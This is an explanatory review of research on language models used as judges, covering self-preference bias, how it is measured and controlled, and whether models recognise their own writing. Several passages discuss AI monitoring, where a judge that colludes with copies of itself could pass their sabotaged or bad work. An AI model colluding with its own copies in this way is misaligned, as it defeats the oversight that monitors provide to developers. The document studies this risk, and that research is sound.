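# Self-preference, self-recognition and collusive intent in language models used as judges

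## What do self-preference, self-recognition and collusion mean for a model judge?

A model judge is a language model instructed to grade text, either by scoring one answer or by picking the better of two. Human grading is slow and expensive, so model judges now do much of the work of comparing chatbots, checking summaries and providing feedback for training other models. The judge is often the same model that wrote the text. Self-preference means that a judge rates its own outputs above those of other models or people, whatever the cause and whether or not the outputs deserve it. Self-recognition is the separate ability to tell its own outputs from those of others. Collusion is a much stronger idea. It means that a model approves bad work by a copy of itself in order to help the copy.

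AI safety researchers discuss self-preference, self-recognition and collusion together because a developer may use one copy of a model to monitor another, and a model that is lenient toward its own kind is a poor monitor. Most of the measurements, though, are of self-preference, and the conclusions they can support depend on how a judge reaches its verdict.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the two formats that most later work uses. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score. Pairwise comparison becomes hard to manage as the number of models grows (ten models already make 45 pairs per question). Single-answer grading can miss small differences, and its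 scores may shift when the judge model changes. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 as a pairwise judge agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This partly explains why the method spread.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Experimenters use these probabilities to measure how strongly a judge prefers one text to another, which its answer alone doesn't show. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave a judge a news article and two summaries and told it to answer only "1" or "2". They then took the probabilities of those two tokens and rescaled them to sum to one. As a hypothetical example, if the judge assigns 0.54 to "1" and 0.36 to "2", with the rest on other tokens,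 its preference for summary 1 is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6.

The number also depends on which summary comes first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get two nearly equal answers, then showed each pair to several judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 24%, and in 75% it chose whichever answer came first. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiments with summaries, swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference on 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's on 58% and Llama 2's on 89%.

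The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison twice, once in each order. Zheng's group counted a win only when an answer won in both orders and called everything else a tie. Panickssery's group averaged the two probabilities, so a judge that gives its own summary 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second ends up at 0.6. Averaging cancels the position bias but also hides it. Llama 2's average self-preference on one dataset was 0.511, close to the 0.5 that means no preference, but its choice flipped with the order on about three quarters of those pairs, so it was mostly choosing by position. Swapping the order can also lower accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports drops of 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points for three judges on adversarial test items.

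Token probabilities help with single scores too. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed that a judge with a scale from 1 to 5 tends to return whole numbers, and often the same one again and again, which leaves many ties. They took a weighted average instead:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Here the $s_i$ are the possible scores and $p(s_i)$ is the probability the judge gives each. A judge with 0.5 on "3", 0.4 on "4" and 0.1 on "5" returns 3.6 rather than 3. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, so they were estimated from the frequencies of scores in 20 sampled answers. To make individual scores comparable with pairwise ones, Panickssery's group divided each summary's score by the sum of the two summaries' scores. The forum post that accompanied their paper, also titled *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, has an example: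 if GPT-4 gives its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary 2.0, Claude's share is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4 and GPT-4's own share is 0.6.

### Perplexity

One property of a text comes up in many attempts to explain self-preference, namely how predictable the judge finds it. The standard measure is perplexity, which Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines as the exponentiated average negative log-likelihood of a sequence. For a text of $N$ tokens:

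$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \right)$$

The term $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. Singh (2023), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, writes perplexity as the $N$th root of one over the probability of the whole text, which is easier to calculate by hand.

If each word in "The storm closed schools" is one token, and a model gives the four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, the product of those probabilities is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so the model was on average as unsure as if it had faced four equally likely words at every step. If "closed" is replaced with the more unusual word "shuttered", which has a probability of 1/128, and the other probabilities stay the same, the product falls to 1/4096 and the perplexity doubles to 8.

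Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Another model might assign "shuttered" a fairly high probability. A model's own outputs usually have low perplexity for that model, because it generated them by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability.

### Where the finding came from

Zheng's group borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and looked for the effect by comparing win rates under model judges with win rates under human judges. GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one. But these judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, the data were few, and it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. The group therefore wrote that their study could not determine whether the bias existed. Some later citations omit this caution. For example,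 *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes those preliminary experiments as indicating that the bias exists.

The G-EVAL paper had reported a similar result. It used news summaries written by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, along with human judgments of which were better. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores even in the group where people preferred the human ones. Strictly, this is a preference for a related model's writing rather than its own. Liu, Iter and colleagues offered two possible reasons. The first is that good summaries are hard to rank. The human annotators had barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second is that the model might use the same idea of a good summary in both writing and grading.

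Later that year Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, made the first systematic study, with 20 automatic evaluators that run on models such as BART, T5 and GPT-3. The evaluators tended to give inflated scores to summaries from their own underlying model, and more so when the size and fine-tuning of the two matched. But these evaluators never answer a question about quality. Their score is the log-probability of the summary, added up token by token:

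$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, \mathcal{S})$$

where $h_t$ is the $t$th token of the summary, $\mathcal{S}$ is the source article or a reference summary, and $w_t$ is a weight, normally the same for every token. With $w_t = 1/m$ this is exactly minus the logarithm of the perplexity. A model's own text scoring well on such a measure is close to what the arithmetic alone would lead one to expect, so the study is weak evidence about judges that read two answers and choose. For those, the pattern has nonetheless kept turning up. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds it in recent judges that handle images as well as text.

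Self-preference became more than a nuisance for people who run leaderboards when model judges began to be used for supervision. Panickssery and colleagues pointed to reward modelling, where one model's scores steer the training of another, and to constitutional AI, where a model critiques outputs against written principles. A scorer that favours models like itself supervises them less well, and training on its feedback can amplify the bias. They also described an adversarial case in which an attacking model recognises the defending model as the same model, and so effectively has access to the defender's internals.

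The same worry applies to monitors, which are models that check another model's outputs or actions for errors or harm. If both are the same model, whatever makes it rate its own summaries generously might also make it lenient toward its own sabotaged code. That would depend on what causes the generosity.

### Six explanations of one result

Suppose an article reports that a council has closed a bridge after inspectors found cracks, and that repairs could take until spring. The judge's own model wrote: "The council has closed the bridge until spring after inspectors found cracks." Another model wrote: "Cracks have shut the town's bridge, and repairs may last until spring." The judge sees both without names and, averaged over the two orders, puts 0.7 on its own. Any of these would account for it:

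- The text is better: it names who closed the bridge and why, and a fair reader might choose it too.
- The judge is guessing: it cannot separate two such similar summaries, and this time the guess fell on its own.
- The judge favours predictable text: "The council has closed the bridge" has a lower perplexity for it than "Cracks have shut the town's bridge".
- The judge shares the author's beliefs: the author took "could take until spring" for a fixed date, and the judge reads the article the same way and sees no mistake.
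- The judge recognises the author: something in the phrasing marks the summary as its own, and that raises the score.
- The judge means to help: it takes the summary for a copy's work and picks it so that the copy does well, faults and all.

The 0.7 is the same in every case.

The oldest complaint about measurements of self-preference is that a judge may favor its own text because that text is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) objects that ordinary win rates cannot separate a strong model's bias from its real superiority. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always prefers its own output to a much weaker rival's and is always right. Researchers therefore distinguish legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own output is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse.

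"Higher" is also ambiguous. It can mean higher than the rival text, or higher than other judges would rank the same text. A judge can overrate its own text compared with other judges and still prefer the rival's. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, the model Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did.

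A judge's guesses can look like self-preference when a researcher keeps only the pairs in which the judge's own answer is the worse one, a natural step when looking for harmful self-preference. Over many unselected pairs, guesses should average out at 0.5, but in this subset every guess in favor of the judge's own answer counts as bias. Guesses are also most likely in these pairs, because many studies find that a judge's accuracy at a task correlates with its accuracy at grading that task, according to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*.

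*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) argues for the familiarity explanation, that a judge favors text it finds predictable. On this view, the judge would favor another author's text just as much if it were equally predictable. A reader commenting under the forum post makes the case for shared beliefs, reasoning that a judge grades an answer by, in effect, answering the question again and comparing. Two instances of one model will agree more often than two different models, just as one person's answers on two occasions will agree more often than two people's. This agreement doesn't require loyalty, but a monitor that shares the blind spots of the model it monitors would still miss that model's mistakes.

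Panickssery and colleagues found that when two models each compare their own summaries with the other's, their preferences for their own add up to more than 1. If model A wrote the better summaries and both models judged accurately, A might give its own 0.7 and model B give its own 0.3, for a sum of 1. If they instead give 0.7 and 0.6, each must be choosing itself on some of the same pairs, and they cannot both be right on those pairs. A difference in quality therefore can't fully explain the result, but a difference in quality combined with one bad judge could. If A judges accurately at 0.7 and B guesses at 0.5, the sum is 1.2. Llama 2, whose choices flipped on most pairs, came close to guessing.

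The explanations can also affect one another. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) finds that models decide which text is their own partly by which they think is better, so a judge may "recognise" a summary as its own because it already rates it highly.

### Two senses of "self"

Panickssery and colleagues write that they use "self" in a prosaic rather than an intentional sense. In the prosaic sense, "the judge prefers its own text" means only that the judge favours text that the same underlying model wrote under a different prompt, whether or not the model has any notion of itself. In the intentional sense, the judge would represent the text as its own and prefer it for that reason. Under the prosaic reading, self-preference and self-recognition need not occur together, and a model may prefer texts it wrote without recognising that it wrote them.

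Explanations based on better text, guessing, predictability or shared beliefs need only the prosaic sense. Recognition can also be prosaic if it means only a success rate at sorting texts by author. A separate classifier could learn to sort the same texts. Panickssery et al. train judges to recognise their own text to test whether a model prefers a text because it wrote it. A positive result would mean that some cue to authorship changes the score, which could happen even if the model had no concept of itself.

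Collusive intent is a disposition to pass another instance's bad work because it comes from that instance and in order to help it. The judge would have to treat the text as another instance's work, rightly or wrongly, and have an aim that the other instance's success serves. Collusive intent is therefore not a stronger degree of self-preference, which is scored from 0.5 to 1. A judge could have a self-preference score of 0.9 on summaries because it favors predictable sentences, while one that intended to protect its copies might score 0.5, since favoring their news summaries would not protect them.

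## How much self-preference remains after controlling for answer quality and difficulty?

Six explanations could account for a judge putting 0.7 on its own summary, and researchers can test two of them without looking inside the model. If the judge's own text is better, it should also rate higher on an independent measure of quality. If the judge is guessing, it should make similar mistakes about other models' texts. Controlling for both removes most of the self-preference that earlier studies measured, and much of what remains is in larger models.

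### Tasks with an answer key

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks whose answers, unlike news summaries, can be marked right or wrong by a program. These were MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), a sample of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and MBPP+ (short programming tasks with test cases). Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, so that results could be compared across judges.

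The key measurements use only questions where exactly one of the two answers is correct, so each vote is either right or wrong. To measure legitimate self-preference, the researchers counted how many of a judge's votes for its own answer were right. To measure harmful self-preference, they counted how often the judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong.

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with a correlation of 0.80 on mathematics, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on code. These stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, voted for its own mathematics answer, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases on mathematics and 73% on MMLU.

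Those figures are consistent because they have different denominators. A strong judge is seldom wrong, but it usually votes for its own answer when it is. Suppose it answers 95 of 100 such questions correctly, and votes for its own answer on 94 of those 95 and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong. Then 94 of its 98 votes for itself are legitimate, or 96%, while its harmful rate is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

I would not lean hard on the 86%, though.

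The average weights the seven opponents equally, and the rate was 100% against five of them. Those rates come from very few questions, because weak opponents seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong. The rates were 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small.

A high harmful rate can also occur without favouritism. The judge may be repeating an error it made while solving the problem, or it may be guessing. The answer key shows only that the vote was wrong, so it can't distinguish these causes from favouritism.

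### Outside judges as the standard

Most text that model judges grade has no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "gold judgments", the majority verdict of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Its DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgments give those answers.

In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers relative to the gold judgments. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, while their win rate under the gold judgments was 54.5%. Llama gave the same answers only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' ratings alone would have suggested mild self-preference.

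The researchers justify the subtraction with a simple model of a vote. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in quality between the judge's own answer and the other one, and $b$ the judge's bias toward its own. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. A fair judge picks the answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$ and a biased one with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, so over all questions $x$:

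$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

The subtraction removes much, but not all, of the effect of quality, because $\sigma$ flattens out near 0 and 1. With a bias of $b = 1$, the score is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 if the two answers are equally good, but only 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03 if the judge's own answer is far better ($\delta = 3$). DBG scores are therefore only comparable between pairs of models with similar gaps in quality.

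On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, larger models overrated their own answers less. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct overrated its answers by 41.7 percentage points and the 14B version by 2.1. The mathematics results seem to show the opposite trend, with harmful self-preference growing with ability. The difference may arise because very small models can hardly judge. If a model writes poor answers and then picks almost at random, its answers win about half the time when they deserve to win rarely, so its score is large even without bias toward itself.

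The gold judgments also contain errors. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the larger model's win rate was 63% according to human annotators and 66% according to the gold judgments, but the two sets of judgments agreed on only 74% of the pairs. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate, but a bias that all three outside models share, such as a preference for longer answers, would not.

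Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people as the standard. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored one another's answers, and three trained annotators scored every answer as well. Comparing a judge's scores directly with human scores would confuse bias with leniency, since some judges give everyone high marks. The researchers therefore fitted a regression, which in its simplest form is:

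$$\tilde{S} = \beta S + \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{own answer}] + \epsilon$$

Here $\tilde{S}$ is the judge's score, $S$ is the human score, $\beta$ measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and $\gamma$ is the bonus for its own answers. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is random error. With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.4 from the judge if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. The full equation also has terms for each judge's leniency, for the quality being scored, and for a bonus to models from the same family.

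The bonus was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. The human scores were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, although all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time. A regression that uses noisy scores corrects only partly for answer quality. If GPT-4o's answers really are better than most, some of that difference can end up in $\gamma$ and look like bias.

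### Pairs of equal quality

Another option is to compare only answers that are about equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* used two benchmark models (GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro) to score 20 other models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale. It treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

The researchers then measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation. They subtracted a baseline from this rate, which was how often the judge chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine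 favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero.

A bias near zero can come from inconsistent verdicts rather than fairness. Llama-3.2-3B almost never gave the same verdict after the order of the answers was swapped, so its baseline and the rate at which it chose its own answer were both 0.7%. The researchers screened for this with pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, and 13 of the 20 judges picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, six had a bias above 0.08, four had a bias below −0.08, and three were in between.

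The weak point is how "equal" answers are defined. The two benchmark models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25 allowed between two "equal" answers. Human experts who sorted a deliberately difficult sample into groups of similar quality agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. Claude's negative score could therefore mean that it underrates its own answers, or that it applies different standards from GPT-5 and Gemini. Still, nine negative results are hard to reconcile with the view that models in general favour their own answers.

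### Comparing a judge's mistakes about itself and others

None of these methods fully deals with guessing on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* sets out the problem by splitting bias into two parts. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let $H$ be the harmful rate, the average probability the judge gives its own answer when it is worse, and $L$ the legitimate rate, the same probability when it is better. Then:

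$$\text{Bias} = (1 - \text{Acc}) \cdot H - \text{Acc} \cdot (1 - L)$$

The left-hand term is the undeserved credit the judge gives itself, and the right-hand term is the deserved credit it withholds. (The legitimate rate, $L$, differs from the 97% for Qwen above, which was the share of votes for itself that were correct.) With Acc = 0.6, $L$ = 0.9 and $H$ = 0.4, the undeserved credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the withheld credit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The bias is therefore 0.10, because the judge prefers its own answer 70% of the time when it should do so 60% of the time.

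The formula also shows how ordinary mistakes can look like bias. A judge that errs 30% of the time, whoever wrote the answers, has $H$ = 0.3 and $L$ = 0.7. Its measured bias is 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12 if it is a weak writer with Acc = 0.3, and 0.09 − 0.21 = −0.12 if it is a strong writer with Acc = 0.7. The same impartial judge therefore appears to favor its own answers in the first case and underrate them in the second. The DBG score has this weakness too, since it also subtracts a deserved win rate from the one the judge awards.

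The paper's remedy, the Evaluator Quality Baseline, compares the judge's treatment of its own bad answers with its treatment of someone else's. Suppose judge $J$ answered question $x$ wrongly and a reference model $R$ answered it correctly. The researchers look for another model $K$ that also lost to $R$ on that question. Its answer is the proxy response. The judge compares its own answer with $R$'s, then compares the proxy with the same answer from $R$, and the difference is:

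$$\text{Excess}(x) = p_{\text{own}}(x) - p_{\text{proxy}}(x)$$

Here $p_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that the judge picks its own answer over $R$'s, and $p_{\text{proxy}}$ is the probability that it picks the proxy over $R$'s, both averaged over the two orders of presentation. If there are several proxies, $p_{\text{proxy}}$ is also averaged over them. A paired t-test then checks whether the mean difference is above zero.

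Suppose the judge in the worked example gives the proxies a probability of 0.35. Its harmful rate was 0.40, so the excess is only 0.05. Of the 0.16 in undeserved credit, 0.14 (0.4 × 0.35) would also have gone to another model's bad answers, and the remaining 0.02 is specific to the judge's own answers.

The researchers applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, totaling 37,448 pairs. Only about 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

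*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the other 89.6% in three different ways. The body attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. The abstract applies the figure to the examples that remain significant, which is nearly the opposite. The lay summary gives it as the share of reported instances that lack the signature of real self-preference, which is a count of cases rather than an amount of bias. The body's wording is the one to use because it fits the detailed results. Across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside the news summaries, the control reduces the harmful rate by an unweighted average of 89.6%.

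The 10.4% is an average and does not describe any particular judge. A judge that favours the proxies over itself counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets judges with a real excess. On MATH500, the average reduction is almost 99%, but the excess for individual judges ranges from −5.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 20.0 points for Qwen2.5-72B.

### The original summarisation results

The control has its most surprising effect on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. On the CNN/DailyMail articles, GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries a probability of 49.2%, which was 17.8 points lower than the roughly 67% it gave the proxies' worse summaries. On the XSum articles, it was 22.8 points lower. For GPT-3.5, it was 22.2 points lower on CNN/DailyMail and 19.8 points lower on XSum.

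Taken literally, the results show that both models judged their own bad summaries more harshly than other models' bad summaries. But the proxies for GPT-4 came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer models. GPT-5 labeled a summary "worse" if it lost to the reference, regardless of the margin, so GPT-4 may have preferred the proxies because they were better summaries that narrowly lost. The result removes the evidence that GPT-4 favors its own inferior summaries, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

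This control also doesn't test part of the original finding. Panickssery's group measured preference over all pairs, but the control covers only those where the judge's own summary was worse.

### The excess in larger judges

On AlpacaEval, the control reverses the effect of judge size. The table shows six Qwen2.5 judges, each comparing answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The two middle columns cover only answers that lost to Llama's in the gold judgments. The proxy column follows from the other two by subtraction.

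| Size of judge | Probability for own worse answer | Probability for proxies' worse answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge picks losing answers 50% of the time, whether they are its own or another model's, as it would if it were guessing. Its DBG score of 41.7 points was therefore probably noise rather than self-preference. The 32B judge makes far fewer mistakes, but it picks its own losing answers about twice as often as other models' losing answers. Larger judges make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors favours their own answers.

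The excess is also large for some judges on MMLU. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 65.4%. The control subtracts the probability it gave the proxies' wrong answers, about 42%, which leaves an excess of 23.3 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 19.3 points on MMLU and 10.3 on code.

These larger figures are based on small samples, because strong models make few mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B had 58 wrong answers on MMLU, and the 20-point excess for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics is based on only 20. Model size also doesn't fully explain the excess. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model, had an excess of 22.9 points on AlpacaEval with 324 examples. The excess also depends on the task. Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of −3.8 points on mathematics, where we would expect a positive excess if it had a general tendency to favour its own work.

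### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers, lowered harmful self-preference. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate fell from 57% to 19%, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 71% to 56%. Models built on Qwen models of the same sizes and trained to reason at length had even lower rates, 17% and 35%. The reductions were smaller on MMLU, where Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 48% to 41%.

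The harmful rate probably falls because a judge with room to reason can solve the problem again and find the mistake. This would help it reject anyone's wrong answer, so the lower rate doesn't show that the judge has become more impartial. Showing that requires a comparison with proxies.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* compares five judges with and without reasoning, with mixed results. On mathematics, reasoning raised the excess over the proxies from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B and from 9.4 to 18.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU, the paper describes a rise in self-preference, and the raw harmful rate rose for four of the five judges. But the excess fell for all five, including from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison is rough because the runs with and without reasoning cover very different numbers of wrong answers.

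Other studies don't fully answer the question. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, four strongly biased judges sometimes became slightly more biased when asked to explain themselves before choosing. Their bias fell by 31.5% on average when they had to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority of those choices deciding the result.

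Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The ordinary chat model overrated its own answers by 2.6 points, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 4.8, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B by only 0.6. QwQ's low score may not mean that it is less biased. Its answers already had 92.4% of the wins under the gold judgments, so even a strong bias could add only a few points.

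### How well the proxies match

Any result above zero in the Evaluator Quality Baseline depends on whether the proxy is a fair substitute for the judge's own answer. Both answers lost to the same reference, but one may still be worse than the other. For example, one wrong solution to a math problem may contain a subtle slip on the last line while another is nonsense from the start, and a competent judge will reject the nonsense more often.

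This is a particular problem for the strongest judges. Weak models fail more questions, so they supply more of the proxies, and their mistakes are probably less plausible than a strong judge's. A strong judge could then have a positive excess merely because its own wrong answers are more convincing. In defence of the method, the researchers found that the judges' win rates correlated at 0.85 with the average win rates of their proxies, and that leaving out proxies from the judge's own model family made little difference.

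A more direct check used only the two proxy models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over mathematics, code and MMLU, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 4.4 to 2.1 for Llama-3.3-70B. Only the excess for Qwen2.5-72B is still more than two standard errors above zero. The researchers describe these results as consistent with their main ones, and the direction mostly is, but some of the excess in large judges seems to come from weaker proxies.

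Another check kept only proxies that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. If a judge favours its own answer only because it judges C to be correct, it should favour another model's C just as much. For eight of the eleven judges, the excess was zero or negative. It stayed positive for Llama-3.3-70B (13.5 points), Qwen2.5-32B (11.8) and Qwen2.5-72B (7.9). Agreement on the final answer can't fully explain the excess for these three, so something in the reasoning or wording must also contribute.

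The researchers also measured the votes' uncertainty using entropy, which is highest when a judge is split evenly between two answers. On questions the judge had got wrong, its uncertainty about its own answer correlated strongly (0.85) with its uncertainty about the proxies. This supports the idea that hard questions produce unsure verdicts regardless of who wrote the answer. It is little evidence of which answer the judge preferred, though, because a probability of 0.7 for an answer has the same entropy as a probability of 0.3.

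Even if a proxy matched the judge's answer perfectly in quality, the judge could still prefer its own answer for several reasons. Its own answer is usually more predictable to it, follows its habits of reasoning, and may carry marks by which it can recognise the text. A proxy differs from the judge's answer in all of these respects at once. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in a single style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting makes the text less familiar and also hides the author, so either effect could account for the drop. Separating them takes experiments that change one thing at a time, such as training a judge to recognise its own text, paraphrasing its answers, or giving it false information about who wrote them.

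## Can language models recognise their own writing?

Some large judges pick their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. They may do this because they recognise the text as their own, but that can't be the reason for a judge that can't tell its own text from anyone else's. Results from published tests of this ability range from clear success to consistent failure, and most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers asked the question.

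### Choosing between two texts

The most common test shows a model two texts, one of which it wrote, and asks which is its own. A model that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues ran this test on news summaries, and GPT-4 distinguished its own from those written by two other models and by people with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its summaries from GPT-4's.

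Models would produce much the same pattern if they claimed whichever summary was better as their own. A strong model would score well against weak rivals, and a weak model badly against strong ones, without either recognising its own style. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since GPT-4 was no better at telling its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, adapted the security questions that banks use to identify customers. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should let them recognise themselves. One question asked for any entity with three unique attributes or powers, presumably because a model could use knowledge of its own habits to recognise its arbitrary choice. All ten models then answered the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model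 or company, and asked each model to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

Picking one answer from five is harder than picking one from two, so the researchers needed a common scale. They assumed that a model gives each answer a noisy score and picks the highest:

$$z_{\text{own}} \sim \mathcal{N}(X, 1), \qquad z_{\text{other}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Here $X$ is the average advantage that the model's own answer gets. At $X = 0$ the model is guessing. At $X = 1$ it picks its own answer about 76% of the time when choosing between two answers and 49% when choosing among five, so those two scores reflect the same ability.

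When asked which of two answers it had written, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. A model that saw no difference between the answers would choose its own 50% of the time, so GPT-3.5 could evidently tell them apart but usually attributed the wrong one to itself. The models also roughly agreed on whose answers to claim, and their choices changed little when the researchers asked which answer they preferred. The researchers found no consistent self-recognition in any of the ten models and concluded that models look for the best answer, whoever wrote it.

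Some models reached more than 90% on particular questions. The answers to those questions often contained a giveaway, such as a stock preamble, a refusal or unusual formatting.

### One text at a time

A model that sees only one text and answers yes or no can't just pick the better of two, but its score depends on how willing it is to say yes. In Panickssery's single-summary test, GPT-4 was extremely reluctant to claim any summary, including its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to say yes. The probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers still distinguished its own summaries from others to some extent, so its yes-or-no answers alone understate its ability to recognise them.

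*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, could recognise their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, then judged whether it had written each text in the full set. Only one text in ten was its own, so a model that always said "no" would score 90%. No model beat that score, and the average was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

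A score below 90% doesn't prove that a model recognises nothing, though. Suppose a model claims 50% of its own texts and 25% of everyone else's. Its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 72.5%, far below the always-"no" score, although it is twice as likely to claim a text that it wrote. A fairer measure gives the two kinds of text equal weight:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of own texts claimed} + \text{share of others' texts disowned}\right)$$

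The model in the example scores 62.5% on this measure, and one that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

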